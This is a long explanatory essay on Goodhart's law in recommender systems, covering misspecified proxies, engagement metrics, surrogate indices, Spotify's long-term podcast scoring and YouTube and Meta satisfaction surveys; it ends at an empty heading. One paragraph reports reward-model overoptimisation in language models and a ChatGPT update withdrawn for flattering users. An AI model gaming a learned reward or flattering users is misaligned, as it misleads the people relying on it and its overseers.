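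In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras. Similarly, fraudsters on streaming services use bots to play their own tracks for royalties. A label that asks for a shorter song because the service pays by the play is also responding to an incentive, but it isn't cheating anyone. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* considers the adversarial category too broad to be very useful. The streaming examples illustrate the difficulty, since a service can detect and block bots, but to influence the label it would have to change what it pays for or recommends.

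### What the objective leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any measurement error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world and prefer more of each. The proxy measures some of these attributes perfectly and omits the rest. All the attributes compete for limited resources, such as users' attention, and the system keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

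An omitted attribute adds nothing to the proxy, so the system gains by diverting resources away from it. If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people's overall utility then falls below any level one cares to name, provided two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. In formal terms, the set

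{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

must be closed and bounded for every u, where s is a state of the world, U is utility and C(s) ≤ 0 means that the resources suffice. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. The first condition typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing benefits relative to its cost. The result applies to any continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it includes, however the system optimises it.

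One of their examples is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and the resource limit is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The proxy includes only A and B. To use invented starting values, suppose the service begins with a chronological feed that has low revenue and engagement quality but high diversity and well-being.

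| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy, A + B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the service was neglecting revenue and engagement quality. Beyond the second row, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh the gains elsewhere. Raising the proxy by its last 1% lowers utility by nearly 2 points. Utility stops falling there only because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would also use up resources.

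The theorem applies to a system that pursues one fixed proxy as far as possible, but companies revise their objectives, and Meta's engineers limit how far other metrics may fall while they improve one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that under a stronger version of this safeguard, in which the system holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. But a company can set limits only on what it measures, and designers often omit things such as well-being because they are hard to measure.

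The fixed budget is also a pessimistic assumption, because some improvements, such as predicting more accurately which songs a person will dislike, can raise both engagement and well-being. The model best describes a service that has already made most of the easy improvements.

### Popular songs and devoted listeners

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) studied a service that records whether people consume an item but not how much they value it. In their model, the service shows two items on each visit, and the user takes the better one or leaves. Popular items are worth the same amount, V_P, to everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to everyone else, so their average value across users is zero. Leaving is also worth zero on average, and all values vary somewhat from visit to visit. The formulas for the chance that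 the user takes an item and for the expected utility are the same as for choices on Netflix, with the constant equal to zero.

Besbes and colleagues proved that if fans of niche items are rare enough, showing two popular items on every visit maximises engagement. This holds for any fixed weight the service gives to future visits. For example, if V_P = 1 and p = 1%, a fan values a niche item at 99, and the two options compare as follows on the first visit.

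| | Engagement, two popular items | Engagement, one of each | Utility, two popular items | Utility, one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche fans (1%) | 84% | 100% | 1.9 | 99 |
| Everyone else (99%) | 84% | 76% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average | 84% | 76% | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Finding niche music raises a fan's utility about fiftyfold but can add only 16 percentage points to their engagement, because the chance of taking an item can't exceed 100%. A play by a fan who has found their favourite music counts the same as a play by someone who puts on a decent chart song. Since there are few fans, their small gain in engagement can't make up for the losses among everyone else.

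The alternative that Besbes and colleagues propose shows one item of each type until the user's choices suggest that they are less likely than the average person to be a fan, and then shows only popular items. This exploration is brief, because about 91% of non-fans pass over the niche item on their first visit. If the service gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, engagement is only 0.12% below the maximum, while utility is 53% higher. If it gives weight only to the current visit, engagement is 10.6% lower and utility is 29% higher.

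The size of those gains depends on the extreme assumption that the rarer fans of niche items are, the more each of them values those items. With one fan in 1,000 users, the value is 999. When Besbes and colleagues tried a smoother distribution of tastes, engagement and utility clearly conflicted only if few users got much value from niche items. Their model also doesn't allow for people tiring of one kind of content.

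Real recommenders don't show everyone only popular items, either. Doing so reduced engagement by 12% in the Netflix simulation by Zielnicki and colleagues. Netflix can use years of viewing history to recognise many fans, while the service in the model starts with no information about the individual. The theorem therefore applies best to new users and to kinds of music that a listener has never tried.

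### Facebook's weights

Facebook changed its proxy to try to get closer to what users value. In January 2018 it announced that its news feed would prioritise posts likely to produce "meaningful social interactions" between people. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported the weights from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a substantial comment 30. The choice was plausible because writing to a friend takes more effort than scrolling past their photographs, but people also write long comments when they are angry.

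According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and European political parties told the company that they had begun posting more negative material because it now spread further. If so, the weights influenced what people wrote as well as which posts Facebook showed, which makes this a case of adversarial Goodhart. It also resembles the example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose proxy includes engagement quality, illustrated by "meaningful interactions". Utility still falls in the end because the proxy omits diversity and well-being.

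The evidence on the 2018 change as a whole is suggestive. Employees who studied the feed believed it had done harm, and political parties described how they had responded. But the Journal's reporting doesn't include a randomised comparison of the new formula with the old one, and politics was becoming more hostile for other reasons at the time.

The evidence is better for one weight, the value Facebook gave to the angry reaction. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that when Facebook cut this value to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. The weight had apparently made the feed worse without increasing activity.

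### Shorter songs

The way streaming services measure listening gives musicians and record labels two reasons to make shorter songs. Spotify pays for a play once it passes 30 seconds and divides revenue according to each song's share of such plays, so three two-minute songs can earn three payments in the time one six-minute song earns one. Shorter songs are also easier to finish, which helps them if the recommender rewards completion, as press reports say Spotify's does.

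*Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2025) found that the arrival of streaming and recommenders coincided with a fall of about 40 seconds in the average length of songs on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. Schnidman's thesis on the same subject, *Music Ex Machina*, said that these changes had "led to" the fall, but the 2025 paper claims only a correlation. The weaker claim is right, because songs were already getting shorter before streaming took over, and the payment rule and the recommenders arrived too close together for the trend to distinguish their effects. Adaptation is still plausible, since listeners' preferences for song length had not changed significantly and music executives said they had changed what they released to suit the recommender.

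Schnidman also built a model of listeners, the recommender and the labels, using Spotify listening sessions from 2018. Spotify's recommender isn't public, so Schnidman substituted the estimated probability that a listener will finish a song. People finish shorter songs more often, so the modelled recommender favours shorter songs. Whether the real one favours them to the same degree depends on how closely its recommendations follow completion.

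In a simulation with random recommendations, 274 of 1,053 songs released in the first nine months of 2018 no longer covered their estimated costs. The paper's abstract describes the songs that would still enter the market as 33 seconds longer on average, but that figure compares songs that remained profitable (217 seconds) with those that didn't (184 seconds). The profitable songs are only about 9 seconds longer than the average for all 1,053, which is about 208 seconds. The labels in the model decide only whether to release a song, not how to write it. The simulation therefore supports the claim that recommendation helps short songs make money. The evidence that it led musicians to write shorter songs is weaker, and consists mainly of the timing and the executives' statements.

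Adaptation to a proxy also does not necessarily harm the audience. In Schnidman's model, replacing the recommender with random recommendations lowered consumer welfare by 4%, and giving everyone recommendations based on popularity lowered it by 13%. The recommender reduced the variety of songs, but it also made more releases viable and matched them better to listeners. These figures again rely on revealed preference, because Schnidman infers what a song is worth to people from whether they keep listening past 30 seconds.

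### How far to push

For a service that has done little optimisation, a correlated proxy such as engagement is still usually better than none. In the recommender example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, utility first rises from 16 to 20 because revenue and engagement quality start so low. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the additional utility from a small increase in it, relative to the resources that increase uses. In the example, this is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue gains about seven times as much utility as it loses. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and moving more resources from diversity to revenue lowers utility.

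They proved that a proxy built from the attributes to which utility is most sensitive raises utility, at least for some distance from the starting point, provided the system doesn't waste resources. After that, the designers must reconsider which attributes to include. Listening time could therefore be a good target for a young service that people abandon after two songs, but a poor one for the same service ten years later.

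Researchers have observed this rise and fall in language models trained on a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitation, its score kept rising, but the score from the large model rose and then fell. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a later paper, found that this penalty doesn't solve the problem if the reward has heavy-tailed errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to errors that aren't independent of the goal. In the same year, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered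 users, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses limiting optimisation power as one way to reduce the risks from misspecified objectives.

A service can't find the turning point by watching its proxy, because the proxy keeps rising after value starts to fall. But it can often stop short of the maximum with little loss, because near the top of a smooth curve a small step back hardly lowers the proxy, while the effect on value can be large. In the recommender example, giving up the last 1% of the proxy raises utility by 13%. The exploring policy of Besbes and colleagues gives up even less engagement for a larger gain, and Facebook lost no activity when it stopped rewarding anger. The step has to be in the right direction, however, since a music service could also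 give up 1% of its listening time by recommending songs its listeners dislike.

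## The case for measuring over a longer period

Many of the failures in the last section would eventually show up in the logs. A click on a misleading thumbnail counts as a success today, but the viewer may open the app less often next month. On this view, engagement is reasonable evidence that services measure too early, and the remedy is a proxy that reflects what people do over months.

Some experiments support this diagnosis. Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant for some users. Those users worked harder to refine their queries, which could pass for engagement, but gradually came back less often. When Facebook sent some people only its more relevant notifications, they initially spent less time on the service, but after a year they were spending more than the control group. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch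 time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected these cases in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, as part of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

A service could avoid such mistakes by running every test for a year. But platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024) points out that during a year-long test, a company may miss the chance to try better technology that appears, and some users may be stuck with a poor algorithm. Companies therefore try to estimate long-run effects from short experiments.

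### Surrogates

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. The idea comes from medicine, where a trial may measure blood pressure because waiting for heart attacks would take too long. For an online service, the simplest surrogate is the same measure taken earlier, such as days active in the first week instead of the sixth month.

A surrogate index combines several early measurements into one prediction. Analysts take old records in which they can see both the early behaviour and the later outcome, and estimate

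Index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here Y is the later outcome, such as whether the user still subscribes after six months. S is the set of early measurements, such as listening days and saves, and X is what the service already knew about the user. In a new experiment, analysts calculate each user's index after perhaps two weeks. The estimated long-run effect is the average index in the test group minus the average in the control group.

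This works only if the change affects the later outcome entirely through the early measurements, nothing unmeasured influences both in the old records, and the relationship between them is the same in the new experiment. These are strong conditions, and many of the workshop's participants doubted that their own platforms met them. For example, people with more free time listen more this week and are also more likely to stay, so the records exaggerate how much an extra hour of listening would help to keep someone.

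When the conditions fail, a change can improve the surrogate and harm the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose 80% of users who return to a music app in their first week are still active after six months, compared with 40% of the others. The company starts sending every new user a notification on the sixth day. (The figures are invented, but one of the workshop's participants warned of a similar trick with notifications.)

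| | Return in first week | Active at six months, as predicted by the index | Actually active at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notification | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Notification | 60% | 64% | 57% |

The index treats the additional returning users like those who used to come back without a message. But the additional users only tapped on a message, which made them no more likely to stay, and the messages annoyed some other users enough that they left. The company would conclude that it had gained 4 percentage points when it had lost 3.

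The paradox can occur even if returning early does make people more likely to stay. Suppose half of all users are casual listeners and half are devoted listeners. An early return raises the chance of staying by 10 percentage points for casual listeners and by 50 for devoted ones. A new home page gets 10 more of every 100 casual listeners to return early, but 4 fewer of every 100 devoted ones. Early returns rise by 3 percentage points overall, but retention falls by half a point, because it rises by 1 point among casual listeners and falls by 2 among devoted ones. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for auditing proxies, looks for groups of users in which a proxy fails.

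A permanent change to a recommender continues to affect users after the early measurements end, which raises a further problem. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* addresses this by including the treatment as an input to the prediction. It reports better estimates than existing methods on two experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, each with more than a million users.

### Judging a single recommendation

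A surrogate index can help a company choose between two versions of its service. To rank shows for a particular listener, the service also needs to estimate the long-term value of each possible recommendation. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how they did this for podcasts at Spotify, where all three worked.

The main difficulty was measurement. How much someone listens over two months depends on their job, their holidays and much else, and one recommendation makes very little difference to the total. The researchers compare the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. They illustrate it with an experiment that randomly assigned users a podcast from one of two recommenders with very different long-term results. Even with a sample of 2.56 million, total podcast listening over 60 days did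 not show which recommender was better.

They solved this by counting only later listening to the recommended show and using separate data on how long people stay with a show once they have found it. This made the standard error, a measure of the estimate's imprecision, more than 350 times smaller. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the broader measure would have needed more than 120,000 times as much data to be equally precise.

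The method gets that precision by assuming that a recommendation affects only the show it recommends, which Maystre and colleagues acknowledge is probably untrue. A successful recommendation may also replace other listening or lead the user to similar shows, and a bad one may annoy them into closing the app, but the score leaves out these effects.

It is also hard to decide which recommendation deserves credit. Suppose a listener discovers a show on the home page, forgets it, and takes it up again when it appears in a playlist. Either recommendation could be given the credit, and the first may have been worth making only because the second followed. The Spotify method credits each recommendation with the change it makes to the user's predicted habit, assuming the rest of the app keeps working as it does now.

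Coordination was also a problem, because separate teams run the home page, search and playlists, and each usually optimises its own immediate results. Under the new arrangement, each team keeps its own model of what users will do next, and a central team supplies the predictions about habits.

### How the podcast system scores a show

The system starts with the short-term response model that Spotify already used, a neural network that predicts the probability that a user will listen to a show if it appears. Its inputs are descriptions of the user's tastes and the show, along with context such as the time of day. The old recommender chose the show with the highest probability.

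The new system adds a record of the user's relationship with each show. For each show a, it updates several running averages every day:

Z_new = α × Z_old + (1 − α) × (1 if the user listened today, otherwise 0)

The higher α is, the more slowly past plays fade from the average. Suppose the system keeps two averages for each listener, one with α = 0.5 and another with α = 0.9. One person tried a show once, another played it every day for months, and neither has listened for a week. Their averages are both close to zero with α = 0.5, at 0.004 and 0.008, but are 0.05 and 0.48 with α = 0.9, so the system can distinguish the person who used to listen regularly from the one who only tried the show.

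A "stickiness" model then predicts on how many of the following days the user will listen to the show, given their tastes and this record. For shows that are new to the user, the researchers needed only the prediction for someone who has just listened for the first time. They collected data on people who had discovered each show at least 60 days earlier, anywhere in the app, and found the vector θ_a that minimises

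Σ (θ_a · u − return days)²

where u is the vector of a user's tastes and the return days, between 0 and 59, are those on which that user came back to the show. The prediction for a new listener is θ_a · u. It therefore depends on the person as well as the show, so the model can learn that a programme about cycling keeps cyclists but loses everyone else. For obscure shows with few listeners, the method pulls the estimate towards a typical value.

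The full formula for the value of a recommendation is

[P(listen if recommended) − P(listen anyway)] × [1 + V(after listening) − V(after not listening)]

V is the predicted number of future listening days, and the 1 counts today. With a huge catalogue, people rarely come across a particular unfamiliar show on a given day without help. Spotify checked this by selecting recommendations for some users and then not showing them. These users were roughly ten times less likely to discover the selected show. The two subtracted terms are therefore small for new shows, and leaving them out gives

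Score = P(listen if recommended) × (1 + predicted return days)

An invented example shows how the ranking changes.

| | Chance of trying it | Predicted return days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity interviews | 10% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Local history | 6% | 9 | 0.6 |

The old system would recommend the interviews, because more people would try them. The new one would recommend local history, because it predicts three times as many listening days. Maystre and colleagues attribute their results to a frequent mismatch between the shows people are most likely to try and the ones they stay with.

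### Results for podcasts

The first experiment used a banner on Spotify's home page and ran for a week in 12 markets. The banner recommended one show to each user from a list of 3 to 74 Spotify exclusives that editors had chosen for their market. For 37% of users, all the methods in the test would have chosen the same show. Among the rest, the group that got the long-term recommendations listened to the recommended show for 81% more minutes over the next 60 days than the control group, and on 32% more days, even though fewer people in it tried the show. The median also rose by more than 80%, so a few heavy listeners do not explain the result.

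The experiment also supported the assumption that the stickiness model would work for listeners who found shows through the banner. The researchers had trained it on listeners who found shows in many ways, including search, and those who came through the banner might have been less committed. The model's predictions still closely matched how often they returned.

The 81% increase applies to one recommended show per person. Some of the extra time probably came from other podcasts or music, and the banner test gives no figure for that.

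A second experiment, on a home-page row called "Shows you might like", measured all podcast listening, wherever in the app users found the shows. The row drew on tens of thousands of shows, and the experiment lasted nine weeks. In the eighth week, users with the long-term ranking spent 1.7% more minutes listening to podcasts than the control group. Over the first six weeks, listening to newly discovered podcasts rose by 6.2%, and 5.4% more users made a lasting discovery, meaning a new show they played on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. The increase in overall podcast listening took weeks to develop, so a short test would have underestimated it.

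An increase of 1.7% is large for a change to one row of recommendations and makes it unlikely that the system merely moved listening from one podcast to another. But it could still have moved people from music to podcasts. The experiment also did not show that more people kept using Spotify. The three app-wide results all concern podcast listening, and the researchers' mathematical model assumes that recommendations do not affect whether people leave.

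### Learning from early feedback

A model that learns from 60 days of listening can't evaluate a podcast that came out last week. Spotify's system at first gave all such shows the same standard stickiness value, so it could not distinguish promising new shows from dull ones. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn from the days of listening available so far. In machine learning, a bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options of unknown value and gets results only for those it chooses.

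The method represents each person's first 60 days with a show as 60 entries, with a 1 for each day they listened. It uses data on earlier shows to estimate how listening on different days is related, for example how well listening in the first ten days predicts the total. The algorithm uses these relationships as its starting estimate for a new show and updates the estimate daily as more entries arrive.

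Suppose that listeners return to past shows on 6 days on average, that this average varies between shows with a standard deviation of 3, and that it has a correlation of 0.8 with the return rate in the first ten days. (These figures are invented.) A new show's early return rate is two standard deviations above normal. If beliefs follow normal distributions, as the method assumes, the updated forecast is

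6 + 0.8 × 2 × 3 = 10.8 days

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 1.8 days, so the algorithm has learned a good deal 50 days before it could have counted the actual total.

The algorithm chooses a show by Thompson sampling. It draws one plausible value for each show from its current forecast for that show, then recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with an uncertain forecast sometimes gets the highest draw, so the method explores by occasionally recommending shows whose value is still unclear. The researchers also proved a limit on how far the recommendations can fall short, on average, of the best show. The limit is lower when early feedback removes more of the uncertainty about a show's true value. In the example, uncertainty falls from 3 days to 1.8, which lowers the limit by the same 40% before any 60-day totals are available.

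The researchers used real Spotify data to simulate choosing among 200 podcasts. An algorithm that judged shows by whether people returned the next day never learned to choose well. One that waited for complete 60-day totals did equally badly until day 60 and then improved. The algorithm that used partial feedback did nearly as well as an imaginary one that could see all 60 days immediately. When the researchers removed what the partial-feedback algorithm had learned from earlier shows, it did about as badly as the one that waited. The method therefore depends on new shows following similar patterns to old ones.

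Spotify then tested the forecasts for two months in an experiment with hundreds of millions of users. The version tested ranked shows by expected value and did not deliberately explore. The control group used Maystre and colleagues' system. For recently released shows, each recommendation shown led to nearly 30% more discoveries and over 50% more listening during the next 60 days. Across all shows, 60-day listening minutes per recommendation rose by more than 10%, while discoveries fell slightly. Since the control group's system already aimed at 60-day listening, most of the gain for new shows came from learning about them sooner. Spotify has since adopted the method for podcast recommendations in several parts of the app.

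### What frequent visitors do

Both Spotify systems look for habits with individual shows. Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, looked for more general patterns of behaviour that precede more frequent visits. They followed 2 million people who at first rarely visited a recommendation platform with billions of users. Five months later, only about 2.3% of them had become frequent visitors.

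The researchers compared five kinds of behaviour:

- the diversity of topics that people consumed
- how often they repeated the same items
- the share of items they finished or spent a long time on
- the share of their topics to which they kept returning
- how soon they came back to particular pages, such as the home page

People who became frequent visitors covered more topics than before, but also repeated more items and concentrated more on favourite topics. The share of topics to which they kept returning rose from 15.3% to 46.9%.

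A model using these behaviours from the first four weeks could predict moderately well who would become a frequent visitor. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who did not, it ranked the first higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people with similar initial activity, this fell to about 61%, which suggests that part of the prediction came from how active people already were.

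They chose two surrogates that predicted well across most of these groups, the time between visits to the home page and the diversity of topics. They measured diversity as

D = −Σ p_i ln(p_i)

where p_i is the share of a person's consumption on topic i. It is 0.69 for two equally common topics and 1.61 for five. They then changed the reward on which they trained a live recommender. One version multiplied the usual reward for an item by e^(5 × change in D), so an item that raised a person's diversity by 0.1 earned 65% more. Another multiplied the reward by 11 if the person soon came back to the home page and watched or read something at length.

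Both versions increased visits in live experiments. These experiments are much better evidence than the prediction model, since people with more free time might both explore more topics and visit more often. For home-page returns, however, the surrogate is almost the same as the outcome, so the success shows that a recommender can get people to come back by rewarding items that bring them back. Wang and colleagues call the outcome "long-term user experience", but define it by how often people visit. The other three kinds of behaviour may be useful for prediction, but nobody tested them as rewards in these experiments.

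### Comparing surrogates with longer tests

Netflix can check its surrogates against longer experiments. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 past experiments with 1,098 test groups to predict the effects on day 63 from the first 14 days of the same measure. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusions as the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

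But the surrogate identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were worth launching according to the longer measurement. The two results are compatible because most experiments find no clear effect, and the two measurements easily agree on those. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are worth launching. A surrogate that finds 35 of them, misses 15 and wrongly selects another 15 agrees with the longer measurement 97% of the time but still misses 30% of the worthwhile changes.

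Netflix has also used past experiments to build a new proxy. Its researchers combined several measures based on how changes in each had related to changes in the company's main long-term metric. They then asked which rule for launching changes would have produced the greatest total benefit across 123 past experiments on engagement. The new proxy beat the old one, and Netflix had calculated it for 257 experiments by the time *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) appeared.

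This approach is safer than deriving a surrogate from ordinary user records, because random assignment removes systematic differences between groups, such as how much free time people have. On the music service Pandora, researchers compared a 21-month advertising experiment with estimates from ordinary records. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. But learning from experiments requires many long ones, which few companies have. Noise can also create a false relationship between early and late results. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic listeners, it will look better on both measures even if the change did nothing.

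Most participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues considered reversals between short-run and long-run effects rare. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Participants also found that complicated indices rarely predicted long-run effects much better than the early value of the outcome did. The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. For example, notification badges on Pinterest's app icon initially increased daily users by 7%, but the increase later fell to 2.5%.

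Short tests are adequate for most decisions if reversals are that rare, but the evidence comes mainly from changes that companies chose to test for a long time. Companies usually stop experiments that are going badly, so they seldom find out whether an early loss would have turned into a gain. The known reversals are also concentrated in changes to content quality, which include changes that affect clickbait. Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users, and the rules against clickbait were among the most important of these. The users were seeing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but they were less active than everyone else after two years. A short-term proxy may therefore be accurate for thousands of changes to buttons and layouts but misleading for the few that determine what kind of material people see.

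### Habit and retention as targets

Some companies now train recommenders directly on whether people return. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a system trained to minimise the time between one session and the next. Spotify appears to be moving in a similar direction with its language-model recommenders. In a job advertisement circulating by June 2026, Spotify said that its Rewards team was developing reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn higher rewards. The rewards would include measures of retention and habit formation, to connect discovery "with lasting listening habits". The advertisement describes plans and gives no results. According to a summary on daily.dev, a website for software developers, Spotify had already trained its AI Playlist feature on users' preferences, and this increased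 listening time, the older kind of target, by 4%.

Rewarding return visits should discourage clickbait, at least when it drives people away. It doesn't help with items that people return to without valuing, such as a series they continue only because every episode ends on a cliffhanger. It also doesn't help with subscribers who stay only because their playlists are there, since they look like successes whether retention is measured over 60 days or five years.

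A retention target may also favour familiar items. If the aim is to get someone to open a music app again tomorrow, an album they already love is a safer recommendation than an unknown band. The frequent visitors in Google's study repeated more of what they had already seen, so a system that copied their behaviour too closely could increase repetition.

The full Spotify formula offers some protection, because it subtracts the listening that would have happened anyway. If someone has a 92% chance of playing their usual news podcast each morning when the app recommends it and a 90% chance when it doesn't, the recommendation gets credit for only 2 percentage points. In past data on three podcasts, Maystre and colleagues estimated that recommendations often had the most effect on people who had been listening less. They had not yet tested recommendations of familiar shows in a live experiment.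 The formula also still rewards recommending an old favourite when the recommendation is what brings the listener back.

A reward for returning also favours some subjects over others. Users of Pinterest, a site for saving images and links, often save material on health but seldom look at it again, whereas they revisit beauty and architecture more. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that when Pinterest ranked items partly by whether people would return to them, saves increased more for beauty and architecture than for other topics and tended to fall for finance and health. But a saved page can be useful even if the person never reopens it, for example if they have already learned the back exercises it describes.

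Spotify's podcast score has a similar bias because it counts days. A daily news programme that someone half-listens to on 20 days out of 60 adds 20. A six-part documentary that the same person considers the best thing they heard all year adds about six. Measuring for a full year would widen the gap, since the news programme would reach about 120 days at the same rate while the documentary would still have six.

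## The case for asking users and giving them control

A listener may think a six-part documentary was the best thing they heard all year, but the service's log will never contain that opinion. Advocates of asking users conclude from this that people have to say what they value. A service can survey a sample of users, or it can give users controls for telling the recommender what they want.

Some people use controls constantly and most hardly ever do, so the feedback comes from an unrepresentative group. The same is true of likes and comments. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) point out in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that a survey shown at random avoids much of this bias. Their review came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Five of the seven platforms already surveyed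 users about individual items.

### From clicks to survey answers at YouTube

In 2021 YouTube published a history of its recommender by Cristos Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building it. In 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, which few people used. It later personalised its recommendations and treated a click as strong evidence that a video would satisfy the viewer. By 2011 its engineers had seen that clicks were weaker evidence than they had assumed. Someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos that seemed to contain it and find a fan talking in a bedroom each time.

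In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommender system, and views immediately fell by 20%. Viewers who find the right video on the first attempt also generate fewer views, so the fall is not evidence of harm. Cunningham and colleagues credit the change with a long-term increase in retention, although Goodrow's history doesn't report one.

Watch time was also flawed because it included time that viewers did not consider well spent. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. It trains a model on these ratings to predict how everyone else would have rated what they watched, and checks the predictions against ratings kept out of the training data.

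Suppose a viewer would watch one video for 20 minutes, with a 30% chance of giving it at least four stars, and another for 12 minutes, with an 80% chance of rating it that highly. The first ranks higher if the service goes by watch time alone. If the service multiplies minutes by the chance of a high rating, the second ranks higher, with a score of 9.6 to the first's 6.

Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that click-through rate and watch time remained important on YouTube alongside the surveys. YouTube doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey answers change the ranking. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has argued that YouTube continued to put engagement ahead of people's well-being.

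YouTube also overrides viewers' ratings in some cases. Satisfaction surveys don't measure whether a video is true, and someone may give five stars to one claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube demotes such videos anyway, using classifiers trained on the judgements of human evaluators.

### How a few answers can rank everything

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a current system for short videos in more detail. Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they were just shown matches their interests. This produces thousands of answers a day, compared with the trillions of behavioural signals that Spotify collects.

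The people who answer differ from those who dismiss the question, so Meta weights the answers. The standard method gives each answer a weight of

1 / P(answer | x)

where x is what the company knows about the user. Suppose Meta surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. A tenth of the heavy users reply, and 80% of them like the video. Only 2% of the light users reply, and 40% of them like it. The raw approval rate is 88 out of 120, or 73%. Giving each heavy user's answer a weight of 10 and each light user's a weight of 50 reduces it to 60%, the rate for the whole sample if those who replied are typical of their group. The weights can't help if they aren't, for instance because irritated light users are the likeliest to reply.

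Meta then turns each answer into a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict it. The inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions, such as the chance that the user will like or share the video. Finally, the predicted answer joins the formula that ranks videos:

Score = w_like × P(like) + w_share × P(share) + … + w_survey × P(satisfied)

Since the small model takes predicted actions as inputs, it learns from users' answers how strongly each action indicates satisfaction. In the earlier example of two songs, the engineers had to decide how many completed plays a save was worth. With a survey, they can ask listeners whether they were glad to have heard a song and measure how well saves and completions predict the answer. They still choose the question and set w_survey.

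Meta compared the model with the rules it had previously used to identify users' interests. Users agreed with 48.3% of the matches made by the old rules and 63.2% of those made by the new model, so more than a third of the model's matches were still wrong. The model also found 66.1% of the videos that users said matched their interests, up from 45.4% with the old rules.

Predicted survey answers can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. One platform in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow normal distributions, the video with the highest prediction out of 100 will, on average, be rated about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean (0.2 × 2.5). With perfect predictions, it would be rated about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The platform's predictions therefore achieve a fifth of the possible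 improvement, which can be worthwhile when a service makes billions of recommendations.

Predicted satisfaction is also a proxy, and heavy optimisation will favour videos for which the model overestimates satisfaction. But the service can detect this by continuing to survey random users and comparing their answers with the predictions. A service that optimises watch time cannot tell from watch time alone whether users are satisfied.

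### What surveys cost and what they gain

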